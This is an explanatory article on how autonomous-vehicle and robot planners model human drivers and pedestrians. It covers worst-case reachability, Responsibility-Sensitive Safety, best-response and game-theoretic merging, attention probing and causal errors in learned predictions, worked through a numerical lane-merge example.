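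The calculation also takes a lot of computing, which grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state. Leung and colleagues needed seven variables for two cars, and the computation took 70 hours on a fairly coarse grid of about ten million points. Their car could look up the results a hundred times a second, but only for the situation they had computed in advance. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trains neural networks to approximate V for newly observed surroundings and extends the approach to systems with up to 13 state variables.

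### The merge when the driver may do anything

In the merging example, the worst outcome of merging is −100, and the worst outcome of waiting is 0:

max( min(10, −100), min(0, 0) ) = 0

So the car always waits. With an independent forecast, it would have merged once the chance of the driver yielding rose above 91%. Now it would merge only if the driver were certain to yield. Even if 999 drivers in 1,000 would yield, making merging worth 9.89 on average, the car would still wait.

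A driver who holds speed also loses 100, and so has a very good reason to avoid doing so. But the model includes only what the driver *can* do, not the driver's own payoffs.

The one-move table is a little stricter than reachability would be on a real road. V may stay positive for the first part of the manoeuvre, because a car edging towards the line can still get back. But the car can't complete the merge while the driver can force a collision.

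### Relaxing the worst case

Most practical versions shrink the set of things the person might do, and each gives up part of the guarantee in return.

In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) describe a planner that discards any human action whose probability, given its current beliefs about the person, falls below a threshold δ, and treats the remaining actions as equally possible. In one example, the robot predicts that a person will walk to one of two goals, but the person walks straight between them. An ordinary probabilistic predictor gave too little probability to the middle path, and the robot hit the person in simulation. With the threshold, the planner still treated walking straight as possible, and the robot went around the person safely.

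Ignoring actions below a probability threshold removes protection against unlikely behaviour. The guarantee covers only people who never take an action below the threshold, and only if the model correctly separates their likely actions from their unlikely ones. The threshold also ignores how bad a discarded outcome would be. Suppose 15% of drivers hold speed when the car merges, and the threshold δ is 20%. The planner discards Hold, calculates a certain gain of 10 and merges, although merging is worth −6.5 on average.

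Planners can also use traffic law to shrink the set. CommonRoad's prediction tool, *SPOT*, assumes that road users obey the rules until it detects a violation. It then drops the assumption for that person, which enlarges their set. The car can still be unprepared for the first violation. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call the corresponding standard "legal safety", meaning that the car causes no accident as long as others do only what the rules allow.

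A planner can also start from an ordinary forecast and widen it when the person stops following it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) do this in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, using the noisy-rationality model:

P(u_H) ∝ exp(β · Q(u_H))

where Q is the value of an action to the person and β sets how reliably they choose good ones. Usually β describes the person. Here it measures how far the robot should trust its own model. If Q is minus the walking distance in metres, a step that adds 30 centimetres to the route is about a twentieth as likely as a direct step when β is 10, but almost equally likely when β is 0.05. So when someone takes a detour, the robot's estimate of β drops and its forecast spreads out within moments.

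The guarantee is now probabilistic, because the planner accepts a path if the estimated chance of collision stays below 1%. That estimate comes from the same model of the person. To save time, the planner also treats the risk at the most dangerous moment as the risk of the whole path, which the paper acknowledges is optimistic. Frequent replanning partly compensates for this.

A safety filter checks each action the ordinary planner proposes and substitutes an emergency action only if some possible response by the person could carry the system out of the safe set. In principle, this keeps the whole worst-case guarantee against collision. It does not guarantee a smooth or efficient trip, because the filter waits until the last safe moment to intervene, and last-moment manoeuvres tend to be violent.

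Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021) reduce this drawback in *SHARP* (Shielding-Aware Robust Planning). Their planner predicts when the filter might step in and avoids those situations early, for example by staying behind a drifting driver until there is room to overtake. In simulations with recorded human drivers, it performed at least 16% better on average than a planner that avoided collisions but didn't predict when the filter would step in. The planner assumes that drivers don't react to the car, but it kept its advantage in a test where simulated drivers did.

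A filter's guarantee holds only as far as its model of the machine is accurate. Leung and colleagues tested theirs on a full-size car swapping lanes with a virtual car that a person drove by joystick. V fell below zero with every controller they tried, including the two that should have made this impossible. They attributed this to the steering, which takes about two seconds to go from one extreme to the other, while the calculation had assumed it could move instantly.

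### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, differs from a relaxation in its goal, which is a car that never *causes* an accident. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They chose this goal because a car in the middle lane of a highway, with other cars on all sides, can't rule out a neighbour driving into it. The only way to avoid such positions is to stay in the parking lot. RSS borrows the legal idea of a duty of care, under which drivers may assume that others behave reasonably, and sets out who is responsible when someone doesn't.

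Its simplest rule is not to hit anyone from behind. A following car has to keep a distance of at least

d_min = [ v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max) ]₊

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to a while it is still responding and then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_max. The final symbol means that a negative result counts as zero.

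In an illustrative case, two cars are both travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), ρ is half a second, and a is 2, b_min is 4 and b_max is 8 metres per second squared. The first three terms add up to 65.4 metres and the last subtracts 25, so the safe distance is about 40 metres.

If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof fails and the cars may collide. This is a serious objection, because the rear car can't know how hard the car ahead can brake. A very large b_max would remove the problem, but the distance in the example would grow to 65 metres, as if every car ahead were already standing still, and traffic couldn't flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise the objection themselves and reply that regulators should set reasonable values, since these define what drivers may assume about one another.

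That seems a fair way to assign fault, but it does less to keep people safe. If the driver ahead brakes unreasonably hard, a passenger in a car following at 40 metres can still be injured. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that the rules prevent collisions along the direction of travel, but a regulator still has to choose a value for b_max. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes that choice as a social one, because RSS forbids aggressive driving but permits assertive driving, and a society has to decide where to draw the line between them.

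RSS also leads to a different decision in the merge. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that a car may change lanes only into a gap where nobody else has to adjust, and reject it because it would block traffic. If the driver behind has enough time to respond and brake, it would be unreasonable for them to hold their speed regardless. That leaves a gain of 10 against 0, so the car merges. RSS permits the car to impose the loss of 2 on the driver, and the loss doesn't count in the choice.

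### What excessive caution does to other people

Planning for the worst case is sometimes the safe choice. In one of Leung and colleagues' simulations, the human's car curved into the automated car's lane. A controller that assumed constant velocity crashed into the human's car, while the reachability-based controller avoided both that car and a roadside wall.

The same controller could also create danger where there was none. In another simulation, the human's car stayed in its lane, slightly towards the automated car's side, and the automated car swerved away from it. The simulation had no wall, so the automated car left the road, then overshot on the way back and ran off the other side. On the test track, it sometimes swerved out of its lane at higher speeds. The calculation covered only one pair of cars, so it would not have protected a third driver in the path of that swerve.

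More caution did not always keep a drone farther from people, either. Fisac and colleagues recorded people walking around a coffee spill that a simulated drone's forecasts didn't account for. A drone that always assigned low confidence to its forecasts came closer to the walkers, and took longer to arrive, than one that adjusted its confidence as it flew. The recorded walkers couldn't react to the drone, so the result is about the forecasts, not how people would respond.

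The merging example has a similar gap. Waiting looks perfectly safe because the table leaves out any driver behind the waiting car, who might fail to brake. If the planner applied the worst case to that driver too, waiting would also score −100 and the car would have no safe action left, like the car in the middle lane. A worst-case planner can prefer stopping only because someone has decided which people to include.

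Stopping also delays other people, and those who learn that a car always stops can take advantage of it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that overly defensive driving confuses human drivers, but they did not measure this. Matthias Althoff, one of the developers of legal safety, said in the Technical University of Munich's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* that simulations showed no loss of driving performance. Legal safety assumes that others obey traffic law, so this result is weak evidence about planning for everything physically possible. None of these experiments measured how often a needless stop or swerve causes a crash on a public road.

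## People expected to give way

A driver who sees a car moving into the gap ahead will usually brake to avoid a crash. Worst-case planning ignores that motive, and an independent forecast cannot represent it. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner that relies on it. The planner assumes the driver will respond to the car's plan in the way that is best for the driver. It works out that response for each plan it considers, then picks the plan whose response best suits the car.

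The work is ten years old, and many recent planners replace its hand-written model of the driver with neural networks. Recent planners that predict how people will react to the car's plan still depend on the same idea and share several of its weaknesses.

### Learning what a driver wants

The planner first needs r_H, the driver's reward. Sadigh and colleagues estimated it by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from recorded behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, sets out the method. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

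r_H = w · φ(x, u_R, u_H)

Here φ lists five quantities: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed compared with the limit, whether the vehicle points along the road, and closeness to the other car. The weights w are unknown. To find them, Sadigh uses the noisy-rationality model:

P(u_H | x₀, w) = exp(R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)) / ∫ exp(R_H(x₀, u_R, ũ)) dũ

R_H is r_H added up over the planning period, x₀ is the starting state, and the integral runs over everything the driver could have done. The software looks for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. For example, a driver who always slows down rather than get close to another car must weight closeness heavily compared with speed.

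The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator. The other cars were automated and followed precomputed routes, so they never made room for anyone. The person had to do all the avoiding, which may have made the driver model learned from the recordings more accommodating than most people.

### Choosing a plan by the response to it

Let u_R and u_H now stand for whole sequences of actions over the next few moments. For any candidate plan u_R, the driver's best response is

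u_H*(x₀, u_R) = arg max over u_H of R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

and the car chooses

u_R* = arg max over u_R of R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R))

where R_R is the car's own reward over the same period. One optimisation sits inside the other, because each time the planner changes its plan slightly, it has to work out again what the driver would do about it. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later chapter on this work, classes the problem as a Stackelberg or leader–follower game, with the car as the leader.

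Trying every plan would take far too long, so the planner starts with one and improves it gradually. For that it needs to know how R_R changes as the plan changes:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the direct effect, such as reaching the next lane sooner. The second is the effect through the driver, such as a gap opening. Its last factor, how the driver's best response changes with the car's plan, is the hard part because u_H* is itself the result of an optimisation.

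Sadigh gets round this with a standard piece of calculus. At the driver's best response, no small change in u_H improves R_H, so the slope ∂R_H/∂u_H is zero. It must still be zero after the car's plan changes a little and the driver adjusts. Differentiating that condition gives

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

A simple example shows how the formula works. Let m be how far the car has moved over and b how hard the driver brakes, in arbitrary units. Suppose the driver dislikes both braking and any intrusion that their braking hasn't made up for, so that R_H = −b² − (m − b)². The second derivative with respect to b is −4 and the mixed derivative is 2, so the formula gives ½. For every extra unit that the car moves over, the driver brakes half a unit harder. The planner can use this to estimate how much more room the driver would give if the car moved over slightly further.

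A general-purpose algorithm called L-BFGS uses these slopes to improve the plan. It finds the best plan near its starting point, which may not be the best one overall. The planner runs in close to real time.

### The merge when the driver will respond

In the merging example, solving the nested problem takes two comparisons. If the car merges, the driver gets −2 for yielding and −100 for holding, so the driver yields. If the car waits, the driver gets −2 for yielding and 0 for holding, so the driver holds. Merging is therefore worth 10 to the car and waiting is worth 0, so the car merges.

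The driver would have preferred the car to wait, which would have left them no worse off. They brake because the car has already moved and every other option is worse. The planner used the driver's payoffs only to predict that they would brake.

Now suppose that 5% of drivers are inattentive and hold their speed whatever the car does. Merging is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Merging is still better than waiting, so a car whose planner accounts for inattentive drivers will merge, and it will crash one time in twenty. Merging has a positive value as long as fewer than one driver in eleven is inattentive.

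People would not accept a car that drove like this. It does so partly because the invented payoff table makes a crash only ten times as bad as a successful merge is good. If the payoff for a crash were −10,000 instead of −100, merging would be worthwhile only if fewer than one driver in 1,001 were inattentive.

But a higher crash penalty helps only if the planner allows for inattention. The plain best-response model assigns zero probability to the driver not braking, so the planner multiplies the penalty by zero and merges however large it is. Making a crash worse for the driver as well doesn't help, because it makes braking an even better choice for the driver in the model.

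### Cutting in and backing up

The most striking result of the 2016 work was that the optimisation produced so much recognisable driving behaviour, even though nobody had programmed the car to signal its intentions or given it rules for negotiating with people.

A poster on the project by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues compares two planners at a lane change. The planner that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle plans conservatively and merges behind them, while the one with the best-response model merges ahead because it predicts that they will brake. The objective of reaching its goal sooner is enough to produce this behavior, without any instruction to slow people down.

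At a four-way stop, a car whose objective favoured the human driver going first backed up slightly. This looks courteous to a person. In the model, reversing makes it safer for the human to cross, so crossing becomes the human's best response. Dragan describes this as a signal to the driver, although the planner contains no concept of signalling.

Sadigh then tested whether real people respond as the model predicts. Ten people with at least two years' driving experience drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the automated car's objective was to keep up its speed and avoid collisions. In the experimental condition, the objective also rewarded the car for affecting the human driver, for example by making them drive slowly.

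| Effect the car was rewarded for | What the car did | What the drivers did | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human slows down | Merged in front | Drove more slowly | F(1,160) = 228.5, p < 0.0001 |
| Human moves left or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved in the intended direction | F(2,227) = 55.6, p < 0.0001 |
| Human crosses the junction first | Backed up slightly | Went first more often | χ²(1,129) = 106.4, p < 0.0001 |

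These are large effects. The first two F statistics imply partial eta squared values of about 0.59 and 0.33, so the car's objective accounted for about 59% of the otherwise unexplained variation in squared speed and 33% of that in sideways position. But the second numbers in the brackets are large because the study measured the same ten people many times. The tiny p-values are therefore much better evidence that these ten people responded than that drivers in general would.

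The control condition also limits what the study shows. Dragan describes the baseline as treating the person as an obstacle, but in Sadigh's thesis the two conditions differ in the car's objective. The experiment therefore shows that a car can influence people in the direction its objective specifies. A car following a crude rule to cut in front of people would presumably have slowed them down too.

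A stricter test is whether people responded as much as the model predicted. Sadigh plotted the real drivers alongside a simulated driver who behaved exactly as the model predicted. The real drivers changed speed in the right direction but didn't match the simulated one.

In a separate, direct comparison, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that planning with the best-response model was more efficient than treating the person as a moving obstacle. The later chapter also calls the car's actions "in many settings safer", but a simulator study of speeds and positions can't establish that.

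### What the driver has to see, understand and do

The argument that a driver will give way because giving way is better for them also depends on the driver noticing the manoeuvre, working out what the car is going to do, having time to respond, and wanting roughly what the model assumes they want.

Participants in the simulator could easily notice the automated car because they saw the road from above, with the car in plain view, whereas a driver on a real road may be checking a mirror or a phone. Replanning only partly protects against such inattention. If the driver fails to brake, the automated car detects that they are closer than expected, but a planner with a fixed model of the driver still predicts that they will brake from that point on.

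Adding noise to the driver's choices doesn't represent inattention well either. Under noisy rationality, worse mistakes are rarer, and holding speed scores 98 lower than yielding. To make 5% of drivers hold, the parameter β, which sets how reliably people choose well, has to fall to about 0.03. The model then also predicts that 48% of drivers will brake when the car stays in its own lane, since braking for no reason scores only 2 lower than holding speed. Real inattention doesn't depend on the stakes, so a planner needs to represent it separately.

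Requiring the driver to understand the car's plan is a strong assumption. Sadigh's thesis begins with a driver who extrapolates the plan from what the car has done so far, which is plausible. It then assumes that this estimate equals the true plan because the planning period is short. But for the first second, a car that is merging may look identical to one that is only testing for a gap. A driver who thinks the car is testing will see no downside to holding speed. Dragan acknowledges the assumption and describes later work on robots that choose movements that make the rest of their plan easy to guess.

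The equations include no reaction time. The modelled driver knows the whole of u_R from the start, so they can begin braking when the car begins to move, or even before. A real driver has to react first, and may be unable to yield even if they are attentive and willing. Suppose the car pulls in 10 metres ahead of someone who is closing at 5 metres per second. If they react in half a second, they have 7.5 metres left and can avoid contact by braking at 1.7 metres per second squared. If they take a second and a half, they have 2.5 metres left and need to brake at 5 metres per second squared, which is harder than the 4 assumed for the following driver in the earlier example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. After two seconds without braking, the cars touch.

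The learned reward is the weakest of the four assumptions. It is learned from one person, has five features and is applied to every driver, although some would speed up to close the gap. Sadigh states that the model would not work well in adversarial situations, and found in simulation that a small error in the learned reward could lead to a collision. None of the five features covers principle or irritation, such as not wanting to let a queue-jumper in.

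The planner also accounts for only one human driver. Sadigh calls this an even bigger limitation than the simple simulator, because it isn't clear how to formulate the problem when several drivers react to one another as well as to the car. In the merge, the driver behind might refuse to brake hard because another car is close behind them.

### Probing for attention

Sadigh also gave the automated car a way to find out what kind of driver it is facing, by edging over and watching the reaction. The car holds a belief b(θ), the probability that the driver is of type θ, and updates it after each thing the driver does:

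b_new(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ)

Its reward then includes a bonus for learning:

r = r_R + λ · [H(b) − H(b_new)]

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the belief is, and λ sets how much the car values information compared with its ordinary goals. Attentive and distracted drivers behave much alike when the car stays in its lane but react differently if it nudges towards them, so nudging earns the bonus.

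The merging example shows how much this can help. Suppose, as before, that 5% of drivers are inattentive. When the car edges over, nine in ten attentive drivers slow down, and one in ten inattentive drivers happens to slow down too. If the car sees the driver slow, the chance that they are inattentive drops to 0.6%, and completing the merge is worth 9.4. If they don't slow, the chance rises to 32%, merging is worth −25, and the car goes back to its lane. Overall, this policy is worth about 8 instead of 4.5, and the car crashes one time in 200 instead of one in 20. These figures leave out the burden of the test, which falls mostly on the attentive drivers who brake for it.

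Sadigh tested the method on eight people aged 21 to 26, who either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. The car probed their attention by nudging into their lane, braking in front of them, or inching into a junction. Across this planner and one that only watched, the average estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing planner was more accurate for both groups. When it estimated that the driver was distracted, the car returned to its lane, braked less, or stopped and sometimes backed up at the junction.

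The model represents distraction oddly, though. Sadigh created the distracted driver by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions, so this driver still knows the car's entire plan but cares less about hitting it. Someone looking at a phone cares very much about avoiding a collision but doesn't know the car is there. The two can behave similarly in a short test, then very differently when the phone user looks up.

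Probing can also be dangerous. In the experiments, the car's ordinary objective was inadequate, and in some cases the car came dangerously close to the human's vehicle or collided with it. A test that reveals an inattentive driver is useful only if the car can still get out of the way afterwards.

In one of the simulations, however, the car slowed down and shifted away from a neighbouring driver to find out whether that driver wanted to merge. A driver who did could then merge sooner, even though the car was not rewarded for helping.

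### Mistaking correlation for influence

Researchers can train a neural network on recorded traffic instead of writing the driver's reward by hand. The network takes the car's candidate plan as an extra input and forecasts what everyone else will do given that plan, which is called conditional prediction. In the notation used earlier for crowds, p(f | z) becomes p(f | z, f_R), where f_R is the car's own path.

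Forecasts that account for the car's intended behaviour are useful for planning, but *INTERACT* (2026) reports that most forecasting models still leave it out. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (Zhao, Huang and Song, 2026) describes a recent exception, a model that produces a set of forecasts for the surrounding people based on the robot's potential motions.

In an early example, *Predicting Responses to a Robot's Future Motion using Generative Recurrent Neural Networks*, Eiffert and Sukkarieh (2019) trained one such network on recordings of a remotely controlled vehicle among herds of 20 to 150 dairy cows, and another on video of pedestrians, cyclists and skateboarders on the Stanford campus. Including the planned path made forecasts more accurate in certain close encounters. They then entered paths that the vehicle had not taken, and took the output to be how the animals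 would have responded. Recordings can confirm the gain in accuracy but not the predicted responses to those other paths, because a recording contains only what happened on the path actually taken.

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that conditional forecasts can be overconfident about the car's influence on other people and are therefore risky for a planner to use. Human drivers tend to merge when the driver behind is already making room, so merging and yielding occur together in the data even where the merge didn't cause the yielding.

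Suppose the training data contain 1,000 moments when a driver wanted to change lanes. In 100 of them, the driver behind was already slowing for unrelated reasons, and the first driver merged 95 times. In the other 900, the first driver merged only 5 times, and the driver behind braked in response to 3 of those merges. The driver behind therefore yielded in 98 of the 100 merges. A network that fits these data accurately predicts a 98% chance of yielding given a merge, which makes merging worth 7.8.

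But if the automated car merged at all 1,000 moments, most of the drivers it met would not already be slowing. If three in five of those drivers braked in response, 640 of the 1,000 would yield, and merging would be worth −29.6.

Statisticians distinguish p(f | z, f_R), which describes what tends to happen when the car is observed taking path f_R, from p(f | z, do(f_R)), which describes what happens if something makes the car take that path. Planning requires the second, because the planner decides what the car will do. Tang and colleagues therefore propose treating the planned path as an intervention.

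Better sensing would solve the problem in this example. A network that detected which drivers were already slowing would forecast the two groups separately, and the car would merge only in front of the drivers who were slowing. The error remains when human drivers rely on cues that the recording lacks, such as eye contact or a flash of the headlights.

A different error can occur even with perfect sensing. A recorded path several seconds long reflects how other people reacted to its beginning. Suppose 100 drivers start to edge over, 60 of their neighbours brake, and the other 40 merging drivers see that they have no room and pull back. The neighbour yielded in every completed merge, so a network conditioned on the completed path learns that yielding is certain, when the true rate for a car committed to merging is 60%.

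Generating the forecast one step at a time can reduce this leak from the future. If the other drivers' next movement depends only on what the car has done so far, they can't react to the end of a merge that hasn't happened yet. *INTERACT* adapts an existing step-by-step model to account for the car's plan without retraining. Hidden causes remain a problem because the model learned each step from the same recordings.

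Some planners estimate influence by subtraction instead. The system in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) predicts what a driver would do if the automated car were absent, then attributes any difference from that prediction to the car. The paper notes that a real driver may be braking for someone three cars ahead, but describes the simplification as a useful approximation. The system would count that braking as a response to the automated car, and so overestimate how readily the driver gives way.

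The order of events in a recording doesn't show whether a driver slowed because of the car, either. *Prediction by Anticipation* (2020) starts from the observation that road users act partly on what they expect others to do. A driver may ease off before a merge begins because they can see it coming. In the data, they appear to have been yielding already, so a correction that removes all such cases would underestimate the car's influence and leave the car waiting in its lane again.

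## People who reason about the machine in return

A driver who sees a car about to cut in might brake, or might speed up to close the gap so that the car abandons the merge. The best-response model can't represent the second response, because people in it treat the car's plan as settled. In a mutual model, the driver and the car's planner each choose an action based on what they predict the other will do, and each expects the other to be doing the same.

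Game theorists usually break this circle by looking for a Nash equilibrium, where neither party gains by changing its own choice alone. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues use this approach to plan for self-driving cars in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019). They note that leader–follower planning suits a four-way stop, where cars go in order of arrival, but that in many other situations it is unclear who leads.

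### Three equilibria in one merge

The payoff table for the merging example has two equilibria in which neither side chooses at random. In the first, which is better for the car, the car merges and the driver yields. The car would lose 10 by waiting instead, and the driver would go from −2 to −100 by holding speed. In the second, which is better for the driver, the car waits and the driver holds speed. The car would now lose 100 by merging, and the driver would lose 2 by yielding.

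There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both parties choose at random with fixed probabilities. Let q be the chance that the car merges and p the chance that the driver yields. The driver is willing to leave the choice to chance only if yielding and holding are worth the same:

−2 = −100q, so q = 0.02

Merging and waiting are worth the same to the car at the threshold found earlier, p = 10/11, so the driver yields about 91% of the time. The car merges 2% of the time. They crash in roughly one encounter in 550, and in 89% of encounters the driver brakes for a car that stays in its lane. On average the car gets 0 and the driver gets −2. For each, this is the worse of the two results they get when neither chooses at random.

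In the mixed equilibrium, the driver's chance of yielding depends only on the car's payoffs. If a crash became a hundred times worse for the driver, the driver would yield exactly as often as before, and the car would merge less. Real people, though, presumably brake more readily when a crash would hurt them more.

*Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) gives the example of a pedestrian considering jaywalking. In one equilibrium, the vehicle keeps its speed and the pedestrian waits. For some jaywalking penalties, there are also mixed equilibria. In one of these, the vehicle keeps its speed a quarter of the time and the pedestrian crosses half the time. The two choices are independent, so in one encounter out of eight the pedestrian steps out in front of a vehicle that isn't slowing.

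Equilibria without chance can be dangerous too, because an equilibrium is a pair of choices and each party controls only one of them. Suppose the car's planner settles on Merge and Yield, while the driver settles on Wait and Hold. The car merges, the driver holds, and they crash, because each played its part of a different equilibrium. If each party chose between the two equilibria by tossing a coin, they would crash a quarter of the time.

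Who yields can depend on who commits first. If the driver sees the car commit first, the driver's only sensible response is to yield, which is the same outcome as in leader–follower planning. If the driver commits first by visibly speeding up, the car should wait. Both therefore have a reason to commit early, and an accident becomes likely if they do so at the same time.

### Solving a longer game backwards

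Drivers make many small moves, each in response to what the other driver has just done. The 2018 planner by Fisac and colleagues models this as a five-second game with ten half-second steps and solves it backwards from the last step.

At each step, and for each possible arrangement of the two cars, the software tries every action the car could take. It predicts how the driver would respond to each, adds up the immediate reward and the value of the situation that would follow, and stores the best result. In the notation used earlier, with s for the simplified state and k for the step, the stored value is

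V_R(s, k) = max over u_R of E[ r_R(s, u_R, u_H) + V_R(s′, k+1) ]

where s′ is the next state and E is an average over the driver's possible responses. The software keeps a second set of values for the driver, V_H, and uses it to predict those responses.

The car still moves first within each half-second step, so each step is a leader–follower game. But unlike in the best-response model, the driver responds only to the car's current action and expects the car to keep adapting afterwards.

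An extra step in the merging example shows the difference. Suppose that just before the car can merge, the driver can close the gap, losing 1 by doing so. Once the gap is closed, merging would cause a crash whatever the driver did next. A driver who reasons backwards from the merge sees that leaving the gap open means having to yield and losing 2, while closing it loses only 1, because the car will detect that the gap has gone and wait. So the driver closes the gap. The best-response model predicts that the driver will leave it open, because its driver believes the car will merge regardless and so expects closing the gap to cause a crash.

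To keep the computation manageable, the smaller version of the game describes the two cars with three numbers: the distance between them along the road, their difference in speed, and the automated car's position across the road. It has about 74,000 states and assumes that the human stays in the left lane. A larger version, with about 227,000 states, also lets the human change lanes.

The five-second game is too crude to steer a car, so a second planner works out detailed movements for the next half second, in steps of a tenth of a second. It adds to the plan's score the stored value V_R of the situation in which the plan would end. Chess programs similarly search a few moves ahead and then score the resulting position. The car can look up the stored values as it drives, but someone has to compute them in advance for each kind of situation.

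### What happened in the simulated tests

Fisac and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated two-lane highway with one other car. A program simulated that car's human driver. It optimised its own short-term path and correctly predicted the automated car's movements for the next half second. The results therefore show how the planner performs with this kind of simulated driver, but provide little evidence of how people would react to the planner.

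They compared the full planner with the short-term planner alone:

| Starting position | Short-term planner alone | With the five-second game |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead, in the next lane | Merged slowly | Merged quickly |
| Behind, in the next lane | Overtook but never merged | Overtook and merged in front |
| Behind, in the same lane | Sped up, then braked and stayed behind | Changed lanes and overtook |

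In the overtaking test, success meant getting in front of the human, and the car's objective rewarded it for being ahead. One version reached nearly 40 metres per second (144 km/h), about 5 metres per second above its target speed. The version that allowed the human to change lanes began by driving up close behind them, because the stored values implied that the human would then have a reason to move over. Fisac and colleagues call this a "tailgating" strategy, and many drivers would hate it, although it is intelligent by the standard of the car's objective.

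They then tested where the improvement came from. The five-second game might have helped only by letting the car look further ahead, so they extended the short-term planner to two seconds and started its search from several different manoeuvres. The planner could no longer run in real time, and the car still failed to overtake. When the human held a steady 24 metres per second, well below the usual highway speed of 30, the car came up behind and had to brake abruptly. At every moment, its planner had predicted that the human would accelerate as hard as possible over the next second to make room. Looking further ahead didn't help because the planner's model of what the human knew and would do was wrong.

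Fisac and colleagues next added the influence term from the best-response planner, which they had left out of the main tests. This term estimates how much more the driver would give way if the car pushed a little harder. With it included, the car in the harder merge tried to move over before it had passed the human, and the two collided. One version also became more aggressive when overtaking. In other situations the term made no difference, and since it took a lot of computation, the researchers recommended omitting it for these manoeuvres.

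The collision is the paper's clearest evidence against treating people as pure followers, but it is from a single simulated scenario, and the paper doesn't estimate how often such collisions would occur. The other car failed to make way partly because its simulated driver looked only half a second ahead.

### How reliable the driver has to be

The driver in the five-second game doesn't always choose the best action. Fisac and colleagues used noisy rationality, with β again setting how reliably the driver picks good actions. With only two actions to choose from, the model becomes

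odds of choosing the better action = exp(β × difference in value)

In the merging example, yielding to a merging car is worth 98 more to the driver than holding speed, so the odds that the driver yields are exp(98β) to 1. The car needs odds better than 10 to 1 before merging beats waiting. So it merges only if

β > ln(10)/98 ≈ 0.023

At a β of 0.01, 73% of drivers would yield and merging would be worth −20. At 0.05, more than 99% would yield and merging would be worth about 9.

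The threshold looks small because the payoffs are large. If every payoff in the table were ten times larger, the threshold would be ten times smaller, so a value of β can only be interpreted together with its payoffs. In the overtaking test, the car passed the human when β was 1 and stayed behind when β was below 0.3, but those values depend on Fisac and colleagues' reward function and can't be compared with 0.023.

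Lowering β is a simple way to make a car more hesitant without changing its objective. But as the earlier example of inattentive drivers showed, it also makes the model predict needless braking for a car that stays in its lane.

Noise doesn't remove the problem of multiple equilibria either. Suppose both parties choose noisily with a β of 0.1, and each allows for the other's noise. The example still has one stable solution in which the car merges 73% of the time and another in which it merges less than 1% of the time.

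### Which equilibrium the other person has in mind

A planner that finds several equilibria needs a way to choose among them. Turnwald and Wollherr (2018), in *Human-Like Motion Planning Based on Game Theoretic Decision Making*, first discard any equilibrium if another is better for at least one party and worse for no one. Their example is two people approaching each other on a pavement. The game has four equilibria, and in one of them both people take needlessly long detours. Discarding it leaves one where both step aside equally and two where one person does most of the avoiding.

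This rule would remove the mixed equilibrium from the merging example but keep the other two, because each of those is the best available result for one of the parties.

Among people, Turnwald and Wollherr's planner therefore also observes how they move. Every tenth of a second, it solves a new game, checks which of the previous equilibria best matches everyone's latest movements, and picks the new equilibrium most similar to that one. A driver starting to slow down would suggest the Merge and Yield equilibrium. This works only if the driver shows their intention early enough, and it can fail if the driver is also watching the car for signs of what it will do.

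People seem to use their relative positions to decide who goes first when neither has right of way. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had nine pairs of people drive towards a point where their lanes merged. The participants could control only their speed, couldn't see or hear each other, and had been told that neither car had right of way. If both kept their initial speed, they would always collide. The researchers varied the starting positions and speeds, and in five of the ten uneven set-ups the same side went first in every trial that didn't end in a collision. A driver who was on course to arrive further ahead was much more likely to go first.

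When neither driver had an advantage, either was about equally likely to go first, and conflicts typically took longest to resolve. Five of those 90 trials ended in a collision, compared with 23 of the other 900. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that collisions are most likely when nothing singles out one equilibrium.

The same group describes how coordination can break down in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023). In some simulated trials, one driver started to accelerate and the other braked in response. The first driver then changed strategy and braked too, and one of them had to stop completely. Real drivers in the experiment also changed strategy midway. None of them stopped completely, but some of those trials ended in a collision.

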